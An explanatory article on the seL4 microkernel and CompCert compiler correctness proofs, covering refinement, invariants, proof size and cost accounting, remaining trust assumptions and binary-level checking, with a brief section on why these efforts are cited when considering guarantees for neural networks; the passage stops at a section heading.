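# The seL4 and CompCert correctness proofs: size, cost, remaining assumptions, and what they suggest about certifying neural networks

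## What a functional-correctness proof says and how its cost is counted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer program behaves. A test runs a program on some of its inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. The strongest property that researchers usually try to prove is functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification says on every possible input and execution. The specification states precisely, in logic, what the program should do. The earliest such proofs were done on paper and dealt with simple programs. Two projects of the 2000s, seL4 and CompCert, applied the method to software of practical size. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, opens with both as examples of what the method can do and how much effort it takes.

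seL4 is an operating-system microkernel. A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault in it. A microkernel keeps this privileged part as small as possible and leaves device drivers and other services to run as ordinary programs. A team based mainly at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales designed seL4 and its proof together. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the finished proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. The research group has since extended it to binary code, security properties and further processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*.

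CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning. Xavier Leroy, at the French computer-science institute INRIA, led the project and published the first account of its proof in 2006. The theorem, as *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states it, is that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. CompCert is in industrial use, for example in the control platform for nuclear plants that *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes.

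### Removing an item from a linked list

A doubly linked list keeps a sequence of items in separate pieces of memory, or nodes. Each node holds an item, a pointer `next` to the node after it and a pointer `prev` to the node before it, with the value null where there is no neighbour. The list itself records its first node, its last node and a count. Removing the node `n` takes a few lines of C:

```c
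void remove(List *l, Node *n) {
  if (n->prev) n->prev->next = n->next; else l->first = n->next;
  if (n->next) n->next->prev = n->prev; else l->last  = n->prev;
  l->size--;
}
```

This code is the implementation. The specification treats the list as a finite sequence σ of *k* nodes, numbered from 0, and need not mention pointers. It requires that if `n` is σ[i] before the call, then afterwards the list is σ with σ[i] removed, and nothing outside the list has changed.

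The two are connected by refinement. A detailed description of a system refines a more abstract one when the abstract one allows every behaviour of the detailed one. The abstract description may leave choices open. For example, if it requires only that some entry equal to *x* be removed, code that always removes the first such entry refines it, and so does code that always removes the last.

Proofs of refinement usually use simulation. One defines a relation R between memory states and abstract sequences, then shows that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the code moves memory from s to s′, the specification permits a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If R also relates the starting states, it follows by induction that every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. Klein and colleagues proved seL4 correct in this way, and CompCert's proof uses a closely related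 method.

The relation R only works if the pointers in memory really do form a list. That is the job of an invariant, a statement about a program's state that holds before and after every operation. Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, worked on the list class in Java's standard library with KeY, a theorem prover for Java programs. Their invariant amounts to this:

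- `size` equals *k*;
- if *k* is 0, `first` and `last` are null, and otherwise they point to σ[0] and σ[k−1];
- σ[0].prev and σ[k−1].next are null;
- for neighbouring positions, σ[i].next is σ[i+1] and σ[i+1].prev is σ[i].

It follows that the list has no loops, although nothing here states this outright. If the same node appeared at position *i* and a later position *j*, following `next` from both would visit the same nodes in step, so the last node would also appear at an earlier position. That is impossible, because the last node's `next` is null and an earlier node's is not. The proof of `remove` needs this fact because if one node could occupy two positions, a write meant for one would corrupt the other.

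After the first line of `remove` the invariant is false, because the forward chain skips `n` and the backward chain still passes through it. The second line repairs the links and the third corrects the count. The temporary violation is harmless as long as nothing else reads the list in between, but a kernel has to handle interrupts, and Klein and colleagues restricted the points at which seL4 responds to them partly for this reason. Invariants also take more work than the example shows, because somebody has to prove both that the list functions preserve this one and that no other pointer write anywhere in the kernel breaks it.

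### What tests leave open

A careful tester would try `remove` on a first, last, middle and only node, which together execute every branch of the code. Even full coverage proves little. A shorter version of the 2009 paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* and also titled *seL4*, gives a one-line example: `if x < y then z = x/y else z = y/x`. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 runs both branches without error, but x = −1, y = 0 causes a division by zero in the first branch, and x = 0, y = −1 causes one in the second. The problem is easy to spot in one line, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every such input.

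Java's linked list had a gap of this sort for about two decades. The class dates from 1998 and stores its count in a signed 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1. Adding an element to a list of that length makes the count wrap around to −2³¹. After that, 22 of the 25 methods in Java's general list interface misbehave. For example, requesting the element at position 0 fails with an out-of-bounds error, and sorting crashes. Hiep and colleagues needed 65 gigabytes of memory to reproduce the simplest failures, so an ordinary test suite was unlikely to find them. A correctness proof must show that `size` equals *k* after every addition, so it fails on the addition to a list of 2³¹ − 1 elements. Hiep and colleagues then verified a corrected version that cannot grow past the limit.

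A proof doesn't establish that the specification is the right one. The specification of `remove` above has no clause about releasing the memory of the removed node, so a program that leaks every node it removes still satisfies it. Klein and colleagues concede that an implementation proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts, which rules out whole classes of mistakes. I find this answer sound for a list or a kernel, where people can state what they want the code to do. The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out. For example, the CompCert manual doesn't include execution time or memory consumption among the observable behaviours.

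### Why a small checker is enough

People write large proofs in a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted checker verifies every step. The seL4 proof uses Isabelle/HOL, and the CompCert proof uses Rocq, formerly called Coq. The user types a proof script, a series of commands such as "argue by induction on *k*" or "simplify". The proof assistant expands each command into elementary steps, each of which applies one rule of the logic, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B".

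The part of a proof assistant that searches for proof steps is large and may well contain bugs, but it is separate from the checker. Rocq builds a complete proof object, which the checker then checks. In Isabelle, a theorem is a value that only the checker's functions can create. In both systems, a mistake in the script or the search leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem, no matter who or what wrote the script.

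The CompCert manual estimates that the compiler's proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper and that no mathematician would be willing to check it. Because a proof assistant checks it instead, a sceptical reader needs to read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and any axioms, but has to trust the checker for the rest. Checkers can be small. Ringer and colleagues cite one of under 2,700 lines, built for a practical application in 2003, which is less than 3% of the length of a 100,000-line proof. Anyone can also repeat the check, and Rocq does so each time someone builds CompCert from source.

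The checker can confirm that the proof follows the rules, but not that the formula means what people think it means. Even the display of formulas is a weak point, since Wiedijk showed in 2012 that proof assistants could not always parse their own printed output.

The trusted computing base is everything that is not itself proved but must be correct for the theorem to hold of the running system. Kumar's 2015 scheme, cited by Ringer and colleagues, divides it into formal models, such as the model of a processor; components without a model, such as the linker that joins pieces of compiled code; and the tools that check the proof. A residual assumption is a single condition assumed in the proof, such as correct hardware. Security engineers use "trusted computing base" for the part of a system that can bypass its security, which always includes the kernel. Here the term means the unproved parts,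 so proving a piece of code correct removes it from the trusted computing base.

### Counting lines and years

Program size is commonly measured in source lines, which are lines of program text, and proof size in lines of proof script. The proof-to-code ratio is the number of proof lines divided by the number of lines of verified program. Effort is measured in person-years, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. Cost per line is effort or money divided by source lines. All of these figures depend on decisions about what to include.

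A hypothetical project has 10,000 lines of C. The proof covers 8,000 of them, and the rest is unverified start-up code. The team wrote 60,000 lines of proof about this program, 4,000 lines of specification and 24,000 lines of general-purpose libraries. A tool generated another 12,000 lines of proof.

| Lines counted as proof | Total | Ratio to all 10,000 lines of C | Ratio to the 8,000 verified lines |
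|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about this program | 60,000 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| The same, plus specification | 64,000 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus libraries | 88,000 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| The same, plus generated proof | 100,000 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The highest ratio is more than twice the lowest, though all of them accurately describe the same work. Effort per line also depends on what is counted. If the proof about this program took 12 person-years, the libraries and tools 8, and design and coding 2, then a thousand verified lines took 1.5 person-years counting only the proof, or 2.75 counting everything. The lower figure suits a second team that can reuse the libraries. For the first system of a new kind, someone has to build the libraries too.

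Published counts differ in these ways. For the 2009 seL4 proof, *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives more than 150,000 lines, while the main paper of the same year gives 200,000, including framework, libraries and generated proofs. Some comparisons also mix dates. Ringer and colleagues pair the initial proof's roughly 20 person-years with the 2014 size of 480,000 lines. Dividing these figures gives 24,000 lines per person-year, compared with 10,000 if both figures come from 2009.

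Line counts also depend on notation. Klein and colleagues call seL4's abstract specification one third the size of the C code, which is true when both are in Isabelle's notation, at 4,900 lines against 15,000. The specification is more than half the size of the C code as the programmers wrote it, which is 8,700 lines. CompCert's developers wrote the verified parts of the compiler in Rocq's own language. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* therefore reports a total that includes the program along with the proof, whereas seL4's C code is separate from its proof scripts.

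Line counts also may not show where the effort went. The Java list had 328 lines of code and 632 of specification, and took about seven person-months. Most of that time went into finding the right specification and invariant. Hiep and colleagues estimate that once these were settled, proving all the methods took a week or a week and a half. KeY records individual rule applications (369,026 in this case) instead of a proof script, so the project has no proof-to-code ratio in lines.

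Money is the least reliable unit. To show that proof is affordable, the seL4 team compared it with conventional certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. The 2009 paper gives an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the same rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Neither cites a study. The group reports 25 person-years for all of seL4, including design, which would cost $5 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. That is about a seventeenth of the first estimate but more than half of the second.

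### Why the question reaches neural networks

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates by repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by stored numbers, called parameters, adding up the results and applying a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Large networks have billions of parameters. People who want guarantees about such systems look to the seL4 and CompCert proofs because they are among the few complete proofs of practical software for which the effort was recorded. Scaling that effort up to a neural network requires a unit to replace the line of source code. A parameter is an awkward substitute because nobody wrote it to do a particular job, and for most of what large networks do there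 is no specification to prove them against.

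## The seL4 proof from specification to C code, 2005 to 2009

Work on seL4's design and proof ran from April 2005 to July 2009. The kernel lets programs share a machine without having to trust one another. It provides threads (running programs or parts of them), address spaces (which determine the memory each thread can reach), and messages between threads.

A program needs a capability for every request it makes to the kernel, except a request to give up the processor. A capability is a pointer to a kernel object together with rights to use that object. An untyped capability covers a region of free memory, and a program that holds one can ask the kernel to turn part of that region into an object, such as a thread control block, which stores a thread's state. The kernel creates objects only when a program makes such a request.

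### Designing the kernel for proof

The team designed the kernel so that they could verify it, mainly by avoiding concurrency, because a proof about interleaved activities has to consider every order in which they can happen. The verified kernel therefore runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts disabled most of the time. Long operations check for a waiting interrupt at a few chosen points. If there is one, the kernel abandons the operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation from the beginning, including its permission checks, so the proof need not cover resuming halfway through. Deleting an object can take too long to restart from the beginning, so the kernel saves its progress in the last capability to the half-deleted object.

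seL4 moves memory management to user level, so programs outside the kernel decide what to use memory for and the kernel only carries out their requests. The team therefore had to prove that the kernel's mechanism works, but not that any policy for using memory makes sense. A complete system still needs such a policy, and somebody has to trust or verify the program that implements it.

Most kernel calls also have two phases. In the first, the kernel checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, so proving that this phase preserves the invariants takes almost no effort. In the second, the kernel carries out the call and cannot fail, so it never has to undo a half-finished operation.

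This design slows seL4's response to interrupts. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, accept that the worst-case delay is about ten times what seems achievable. More interrupt points would shorten it, but most of the extra invariants would be hard to prove and take a lot of work. Speed in ordinary use is better. The 2009 paper, *seL4*, reports 224 processor cycles for sending a message, close to the 206 of a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly. However, it measured an optimised "fast path" that the proof did not yet cover. Klein and colleagues had verified the fast path by 2014, when they published measurements showing that the ordinary path took about 1,500 cycles.

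### Three descriptions and two theorems

The proof connects an abstract specification of the kernel, an executable specification, and the C code that runs. The abstract specification uses sets, lists, trees and functions to define the effect of every system call, down to the binary encoding of its arguments. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.

The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, shows how the two specifications and the C code differ. The abstract specification describes it in five short lines that say, in effect, "switch to any runnable thread, or to the idle thread". In the executable specification, the scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority down, discards any thread that cannot run, and switches to the first one that can, or to the idle thread if it finds none. The C code follows the same rule using pointers and packed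 bits. The queues duplicate information already in the threads' own records, so the team also had to prove that the queues and records always agree.

Leaving the scheduler's choice of thread open makes the abstract specification short but weakens the final theorem. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy those five lines. To check that high-priority threads run first, a reader has to consult the executable specification, which is more than twice as long.

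The executable specification began as a program in Haskell, a functional programming language that kernel designers could write and run, and that a tool could translate automatically into Isabelle/HOL. The team connected the Haskell prototype to a hardware simulator and ran part of an existing embedded operating system on it to try out the design before writing any C. A translation mistake cannot undermine the result, because the theorems are about the translated definitions and the C code, not the Haskell program. The team then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much larger than seL4 and relies on garbage collection, which makes timing hard to predict. Hand-written C also left more room for optimisation.

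To state the theorems, the team turned each description into a state machine: *M*<sub>A</sub> for the abstract specification, *M*<sub>E</sub> for the executable one and *M*<sub>C</sub> for the C code. The machines differ only in how the kernel behaves. All three model user programs as able to change any memory open to them in any way at all, so the result covers faulty and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. The theorems are short:

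- Theorem 1: *M*<sub>E</sub> refines *M*<sub>A</sub>.
- Theorem 2: *M*<sub>C</sub> refines *M*<sub>E</sub>.
- Theorem 3: *M*<sub>C</sub> refines *M*<sub>A</sub>.

Theorem 3 follows from the other two. If every behaviour of the C code is a behaviour of the executable specification, and the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the executable specification, then the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code.

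The proofs proceed function by function, since most C functions have a counterpart in each specification. Cock, Klein and Sewell built the framework for Theorem 1 to let several people work on one proof largely independently. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, describes the framework for Theorem 2. To combine the results, Klein, Sewell and Winwood mapped both refinement statements into a common framework in *Refinement in the formal verification of seL4*.

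Theorem 2 requires a mathematical definition of what C code means. The team modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes and defined how numbers and structures are laid out in it. They also restricted the language, so the verified code contains no `goto`, calls through function pointers, or pointers to local variables. For each pointer access, they had to prove that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned.

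The proofs also establish that the kernel never follows a null pointer or crashes, and that every system call finishes and returns to the program that made it. These results assume that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code are correct, none of which the 2009 proof covered.

### Why deleting an object is safe

The proof of Theorem 1 required most of the invariants, and deletion shows why there are so many. Suppose a program holds an untyped capability to a region of memory, creates a thread there, and gives a second program a capability to that thread. The first program later reuses the region for page tables, which determine the memory that programs can reach. If the second program still had its capability, it could request a change to the thread's priority, and the kernel would write the new value into the middle of a page table.

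The kernel could search all of memory for leftover references, but that would be slow. Instead it keeps a capability derivation tree, which records which capabilities came from which. When U has no children in this tree, its region is safe to reuse, and the kernel can check this with a simple pointer comparison. The argument that such a local check is enough rests on four invariants, given here in the simplified form that the team published:

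1. If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If an untyped capability covers part of the region of another, it is a descendant of that other capability in the tree.
3. If a capability points to an object inside the region of an untyped capability, it is a descendant of that untyped capability.
4. If an object *x* refers to an object *y*, then *y* contains a reference through which the kernel can find *x*, directly or indirectly.

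Suppose U has no children, and therefore no descendants. Then no capability points to an object in U's region (invariant 3), and no object there is live, because a live object would have a capability pointing to it (invariant 1). No object elsewhere refers to an object in the region. If one did, the object in the region would have to contain a reference back (invariant 4), which would make it live. Nobody holds an untyped capability for a smaller piece of the region, from which they could create objects (invariant 2). Nothing in the system can therefore reach the old contents, so the kernel can reuse the memory.

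In the example, U has a descendant, the other program's capability to the thread, so the kernel must first use the tree to find and remove it. Invariant 4 also helps with the clean-up, because the kernel uses a waiting thread's own record to find the neighbours in the queue whose records point to it.

This argument is short, but the team also had to prove that every kernel operation, including deletion, preserves all four invariants. For example, any operation that copies a capability has to put the copy in the right place in the tree. The invariants also need exceptions, because the kernel may leave some references in page tables dangling for a while. The team had to prove that the kernel never follows these references.

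These four are among more than 150 invariants the team proved. Some are simple facts about memory, such as that no two objects overlap. Others require every reference to point to an object of the expected type, or linked lists to be well formed. The most complex are specific to seL4's algorithms, such as the relation between objects and the derivation tree, and took most of the proof effort. A type-safe programming language could have guaranteed some of the memory and type invariants without a separate proof, but it would not have helped much with deletion, which changes the type of a piece of memory while the system is running.

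### The length of the proof

*seL4* gives these sizes for the three descriptions in 2009:

| Description | Lines as programmers wrote it | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | written directly in Isabelle | 4,900 | about 75 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 80 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 |

The proof of Theorem 1 has about 110,000 lines and the proof of Theorem 2 about 55,000. The framework for Theorem 2 let the team rely on invariants already proved for the executable specification, so the C code has none of its own. The framework, libraries and generated proofs add about 35,000 lines, bringing the total to 200,000. The team's experience report of the same year gives a figure of "more than 150,000" lines, which probably covers only the two refinement proofs.

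The proof has 200,000 lines and the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, a ratio of 23 to 1. About 1,200 lines of the C are boot code that the team did not verify. Counting only the remaining 7,500 lines gives a ratio of 27 to 1, which describes the work better. Without libraries and generated proofs, the two refinement proofs have 165,000 lines, or 22 for each verified line of C.

Two thirds of the refinement proof is about the design, and the step from the executable specification to C needed only about 7 lines of proof for each verified line. The team had deliberately made the executable specification so detailed that most of the C code corresponds to it directly. With a less detailed specification, the step to C would have made up more of the proof, so none of these ratios measures how hard C is to verify.

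### Person-years

Klein and colleagues published the fullest account of the effort in 2014:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| **Kernel** | **2.2** |
| Reusable frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 0.2 |
| Proof of Theorem 1 (first refinement) | 8 |
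| Proof of Theorem 2 (second refinement) | 3 |
| **Specifications, tools and proof** | **20.5** |
| **Total** | **22.7** |

About 80% of the effort on the first refinement (Theorem 1), or 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. The work on invariants took nearly three times as much effort as designing and programming the kernel. The other 20% went into showing that the two specifications correspond. The proof of Theorem 1 also progressed more slowly than the proof of Theorem 2, at about 14,000 lines per person-year compared with 18,000.

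Klein and colleagues describe the effort figures for the original proof as rough, conservative estimates. For some later proofs, the team counted each contributor's effort week by week. Where these counts replaced earlier estimates for the security proofs, they were lower, so the figures for the correctness proof may also be somewhat too high.

Trustworthy Systems reports 25 person-years for the whole of seL4, including design. Klein's 2010 paper *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the same figure for the verification effort, including exploratory work and models that the team later discarded. About 12 of those person-years went to the kernel proof itself, which is close to the 11.5 in the table for the specifications and the two refinements.

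The exploratory work probably explains why 25 person-years is more than 22.7. If the 25 person-years include building the kernel, the difference is 2.3. If they cover only verification, as Klein described them, the comparison is with 20.5 and the difference is 4.5. The 25 figure is safer for estimating the effort a new project of this kind would take, because a team doing something for the first time will also try some approaches that fail.

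### Dollars per line

Klein and colleagues convert the 22.7 person-years into $362 per line of C. They forecast that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 6 person-years for the proof and 8 in total, or $127 per line. They compare both figures with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest of the seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria. Even EAL7, the highest level, does not require a formal link between the code and the model of its design. They conclude that formal proof costs less than conventional high-assurance development and gives more assurance.

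According to a footnote in the 2014 paper, the 2009 paper's figure of $10,000 per line was a typo for $1,000, so developing seL4 conventionally would cost $8.7 million, not $87 million. Klein cites a 2004 conference talk as his source for the $1,000. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on microkerneldude, the blog of seL4 designer Gernot Heiser, attributes a figure of that size to Green Hills, which sells a competing high-assurance kernel. Green Hills was estimating the cost of its own product, from design to certification. One company's estimate is too little evidence to call the figure an industry rule.

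The comparisons are the team's own. One way to test them is to vary the assumptions. The $362 figure implies a cost of about $139,000 per person-year. In 2010, Klein gave $700 per line for the 25 person-years, which implies about $244,000. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the price of labour and little from the amount of it. The table shows how the choices combine:

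| Person-years | Cost per person-year | Lines of C counted | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7 | $139,000 | 8,700 | $362 |
| 22.7 | $139,000 | 7,500 (verified) | $420 |
| 25 | $244,000 | 8,700 | $700 |
| 25 | $244,000 | 7,500 (verified) | $812 |

Even the highest result is below $1,000. The harder problem is that the Green Hills figure includes outside evaluation and certification, and the seL4 figures do not. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair" for this reason, and because the Common Criteria mostly deal with security rather than functional correctness. He argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification and that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, but he gives no breakdown of certification costs to support the first claim. If the conventional route costs $8.7 million, seL4's actual cost of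 $3.1 million to $6.1 million would leave $2.6 million to $5.6 million for an outside evaluation and for assurance of the assembly and boot code. That may well be enough, but the team's figures don't show whether it is.

The forecast of 8 person-years is weaker evidence than the record of what the team spent. Klein's estimate was "10, maybe 8", and it assumed that the same team would work on a similar code base. At 10 person-years, the forecast cost rises from $127 to about $160. A new team would have the published tools and libraries but not the original team's experience.

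The comparison with ordinary software also depends on this forecast. Klein and colleagues conclude that verified software takes only about twice as much effort as software of ordinary industrial quality. They divide the forecast 8 person-years by the 4 that a standard effort-estimation program gives for a conventional kernel of seL4's size. But the team built the unverified seL4 kernel in 2.2 person-years. The forecast is nearly 4 times that figure, and the 22.7 person-years they actually spent are about 10 times it.

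microkerneldude puts the gap at a factor of two to three, by comparison with Pistachio, an earlier kernel that took about 6 person-years to develop in a similar university setting. This works only without the 9 person-years for tools, which leaves 13.7 person-years for seL4, or 2.3 times as much. The post also gives seL4's cost as less than $400 per line "not counting one-off investments", whereas the $362 in the 2014 paper does count them. Without the tools, the same method gives about $220.

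### Defects the proof found

Writing the proof exposed errors long before the proof was finished. During the first refinement, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes corrected errors in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical design errors were missing checks on input from user programs, and side effects in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere. Some algorithms also assumed more about the kernel's state than was true.

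The C code had 160 known defects. Testing and use had revealed 16 of them before the second refinement began in earnest, and the proof revealed the other 144. Most of these were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update when the specification changed. For example, the interrupt controller signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one piece of code compared the result with null. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already verified the algorithms in the first refinement. Many of the errors in the design and the code were still serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

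The 16 defects found without proof came from student projects that used the kernel and from work on adapting it to another processor. The team does not report systematic testing of the C code, which would probably have found many of the typing mistakes, so the 144 defects found by proof don't show that proof finds nine times as many defects as testing. The executable specification gives better evidence about what testing misses. The team had tested it relatively well by running programs on the Haskell prototype, but still found a surprisingly large number of simple typing mistakes in it during the first refinement proof.

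## What the seL4 proof assumes, and what later proofs removed

The 2009 theorem is about C code, but a processor runs machine code, and the proof models the hardware only in part. Klein and colleagues therefore had to assume that five things were correct: the compiler and linker, the handwritten assembly, the boot code, the handling of caches and address translation, and the hardware itself. Later proofs largely removed the assumption about the compiler and linker, though only for some versions of the kernel, and the other four assumptions remain.

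### The five assumptions

The team compiled seL4 with GCC, a general-purpose compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A bug in GCC could produce machine code that does something the C code does not. Even without a bug, GCC could interpret ambiguous C differently from the tool that translated the kernel into Isabelle, and the theorem would then describe a different program from the one that runs. The linker could also fill in a wrong address and send the kernel to the wrong function or data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a compiler bug in which GCC 14.2 miscompiled the function that programs call to give up the processor on RISC-V, an open processor design.

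Handwritten assembly saves a program's registers when the program enters the kernel and restores them when it leaves. A mistake in this code could give one thread another thread's data or resume it in the wrong place. The C code also calls short assembly functions to control the hardware, and the proof assumes these functions don't change the memory the C code uses.

About 1,200 lines of boot code create the first kernel objects and hand the remaining memory to the first user program. The refinement proof is an induction, so it needs the boot code to produce a starting state in which the invariants hold. If the boot code created two overlapping objects, the proof that every later operation keeps objects apart would start from a false premise. The team had verified a detailed design of the boot code for an earlier version of the kernel, but had not verified the code itself.

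The model behind the proof leaves out the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent address translations. The kernel has to clear entries from both when they go out of date. If it takes a page of memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the program can keep reading and writing that page. The team argued informally that the kernel always sees its own memory consistently, because it maps that memory in the same way in every address space.

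Hardware can fail through design faults, heat or radiation. Klein and colleagues point out that the list of known faults is often one of the longer sections of a processor manual. They also had a milder problem with a development board that frequently raised spurious interrupts. In the formal model, an interrupt that the kernel has switched off cannot arrive, so a programmer could delete the code that handles one, but on this board that code was necessary. The model can include such a fault only after somebody discovers it.

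### Checking the machine code

To remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, the team compared GCC's output with the C code. This is translation validation, which checks one particular compilation and says nothing about the compiler's behaviour on other programs. The procedure has five steps:

1. A tool by Magnus Myreen reads the finished kernel binary, after linking, and turns the machine code of each function into a function in logic. It uses a formal model of the Arm instruction set that researchers at Cambridge had compared extensively with real processors, and it proves that each logical function describes the instructions correctly. This happens in HOL4, a proof assistant whose logic is close to Isabelle's.
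2. On the C side, the team starts from the same definition of the code that the 2009 proof used. In C, global variables have names, while in machine code they are just places in memory. The team proves that it can move the variables into memory without changing what the code does, using invariants from the earlier proof.
3. Tools convert both versions of each function into a common graph language. A graph shows the operations and the possible paths between them, much as a flowchart does.
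4. Automatic solvers compare the two graphs. A solver of this kind takes a formula about numbers, bits and memory and searches for values that make it true. Here the formula describes a case in which the machine code does something the C code doesn't allow. If no such case exists, the function passes. The fast solver Z3 gets a short time to try each problem, and the slower but stronger Sonolar takes what is left.
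5. The results for individual functions combine into one refinement statement, which extends the chain from the abstract specification through the C code to the binary.

Loops make the comparison harder because a solver can't check an unlimited number of iterations. The tool automatically searches for points where the two versions correspond, then uses induction to prove that they keep matching. Suppose a C loop clears one word of memory per iteration, and GCC has turned it into a loop that clears two. After *k* iterations of the machine code, the C code should have completed 2*k*. If the two memories agree at that point, and one more iteration of the machine code has the same effect as two more of the C, then they also agree at the next such point, and so on through the loop.

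By 2014, with the kernel compiled by GCC 4.5.1 at its lower optimisation level, -O1, the method covered every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware. The 2009 proof had already assumed those functions to be correct. The method also failed on the optimised fast path for messages, a later addition to the proof, because that code contains the same special instructions as the hardware functions. Klein and colleagues put the effort at about 2 person-years.

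Developers normally built seL4 at the higher optimization level, -O2, where 214 of 266 functions passed. Of the other 52, 23 control the hardware and have no C definition to compare with, and 15 failed because GCC had copied code from those 23 into them. One contained a nested loop, and 13 failed because of tool shortcomings the team expected to fix. In 2014, choosing -O1 for its more complete proof made ordinary system calls 15% to 27% slower and the fast path 38% slower.

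The result now relies on the tool having no bug that makes it overlook a mismatch in seL4. This is a much weaker assumption than that the compiler is correct, because GCC would have to miscompile the kernel and the tool would have to miss that particular error. The result also depends on the model of the instruction set and on reading the binary correctly, which is simple compared with parsing C. It isn't a single theorem in Isabelle, because Isabelle's small checker doesn't check the solvers' answers.

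The project's pages differ on which platforms this work now covers. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports correct compilation for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it for only one configuration, a 32-bit Arm board called the Sabre Lite, where it covers all the verified C code. Neither page lists it for 64-bit Arm or x86 processors, so the proofs for those processors still assume that the compiler is correct.

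### Why CompCert did not close the gap

Compiling seL4 with CompCert, which already has a proof, would not by itself extend the kernel's proof to the binary, because the two proofs use different definitions of C, CompCert's written in Rocq and seL4's in Isabelle. Joining the theorems would require showing that the definitions agree on every construct in the kernel. It isn't obvious that they do, because kernel developers deliberately break some rules of the C standard, for example in how they treat memory, and CompCert's theorem doesn't cover programs that do something C leaves undefined. The binary check avoids this problem by starting from the seL4 proof's own definition of C and facts already proved about the kernel's memory.

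The first attempt to run seL4 compiled with CompCert also crashed because of an assumption in the linker script, which tells the linker where to place each part of the program. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover linking, so the combined system could fail even if both proofs were correct. The binary check starts after linking, so it covers this step too.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Correct machine code is only as good as its specification, and a specification of system calls doesn't explicitly rule out one program spying on another. The team therefore proved that the abstract specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (a program can't learn information without authorisation).

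The integrity proof starts from a policy that states which components may affect which others. If the capabilities in the system respect this policy, a running program can cause only changes that the policy permits, whether directly or through the kernel. A companion result, authority confinement, shows that programs can't use the kernel to acquire authority beyond the policy. Without this confinement, a program could obtain a forbidden capability and then make a change that the capability allowed.

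Confidentiality requires comparing two runs that look identical to component B but differ in a secret held by component A. If A has no permitted way to pass information to B, the runs must continue to look identical to B whatever A does. This property is called noninterference. It is harder to carry from a specification down to code than integrity is, because choices the specification leaves open can hide a leak. For example, a specification that allows switching to any runnable thread also allows a scheduler that chooses the thread according to A's secret. Each choice satisfies the specification, but B can learn the secret from the order in which threads run.

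The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states the main conditions for integrity and confidentiality. Integrity requires that whoever sets up the system gives isolated components no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs on a fixed timetable. A mistake in the setup can therefore remove these protections even if the kernel has no fault. To reduce this risk, the project also verified an initialisation program that reads a description of the intended capabilities and sets up the system to match.

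The two security proofs took about 4.1 person-years, a fifth of the 20.5 for the original specifications, tools and proof. Klein and colleagues estimate that working on the abstract specification instead of the C code reduced the effort by at least a factor of ten. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $78 per line of code, on top of the $362 for functional correctness. The $362 figure implies a rate of $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, 4.1 person-years come to $66 per line of the whole kernel or $76 per verified line, so the $78 probably refers to verified lines.

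### Leaks through time and devices

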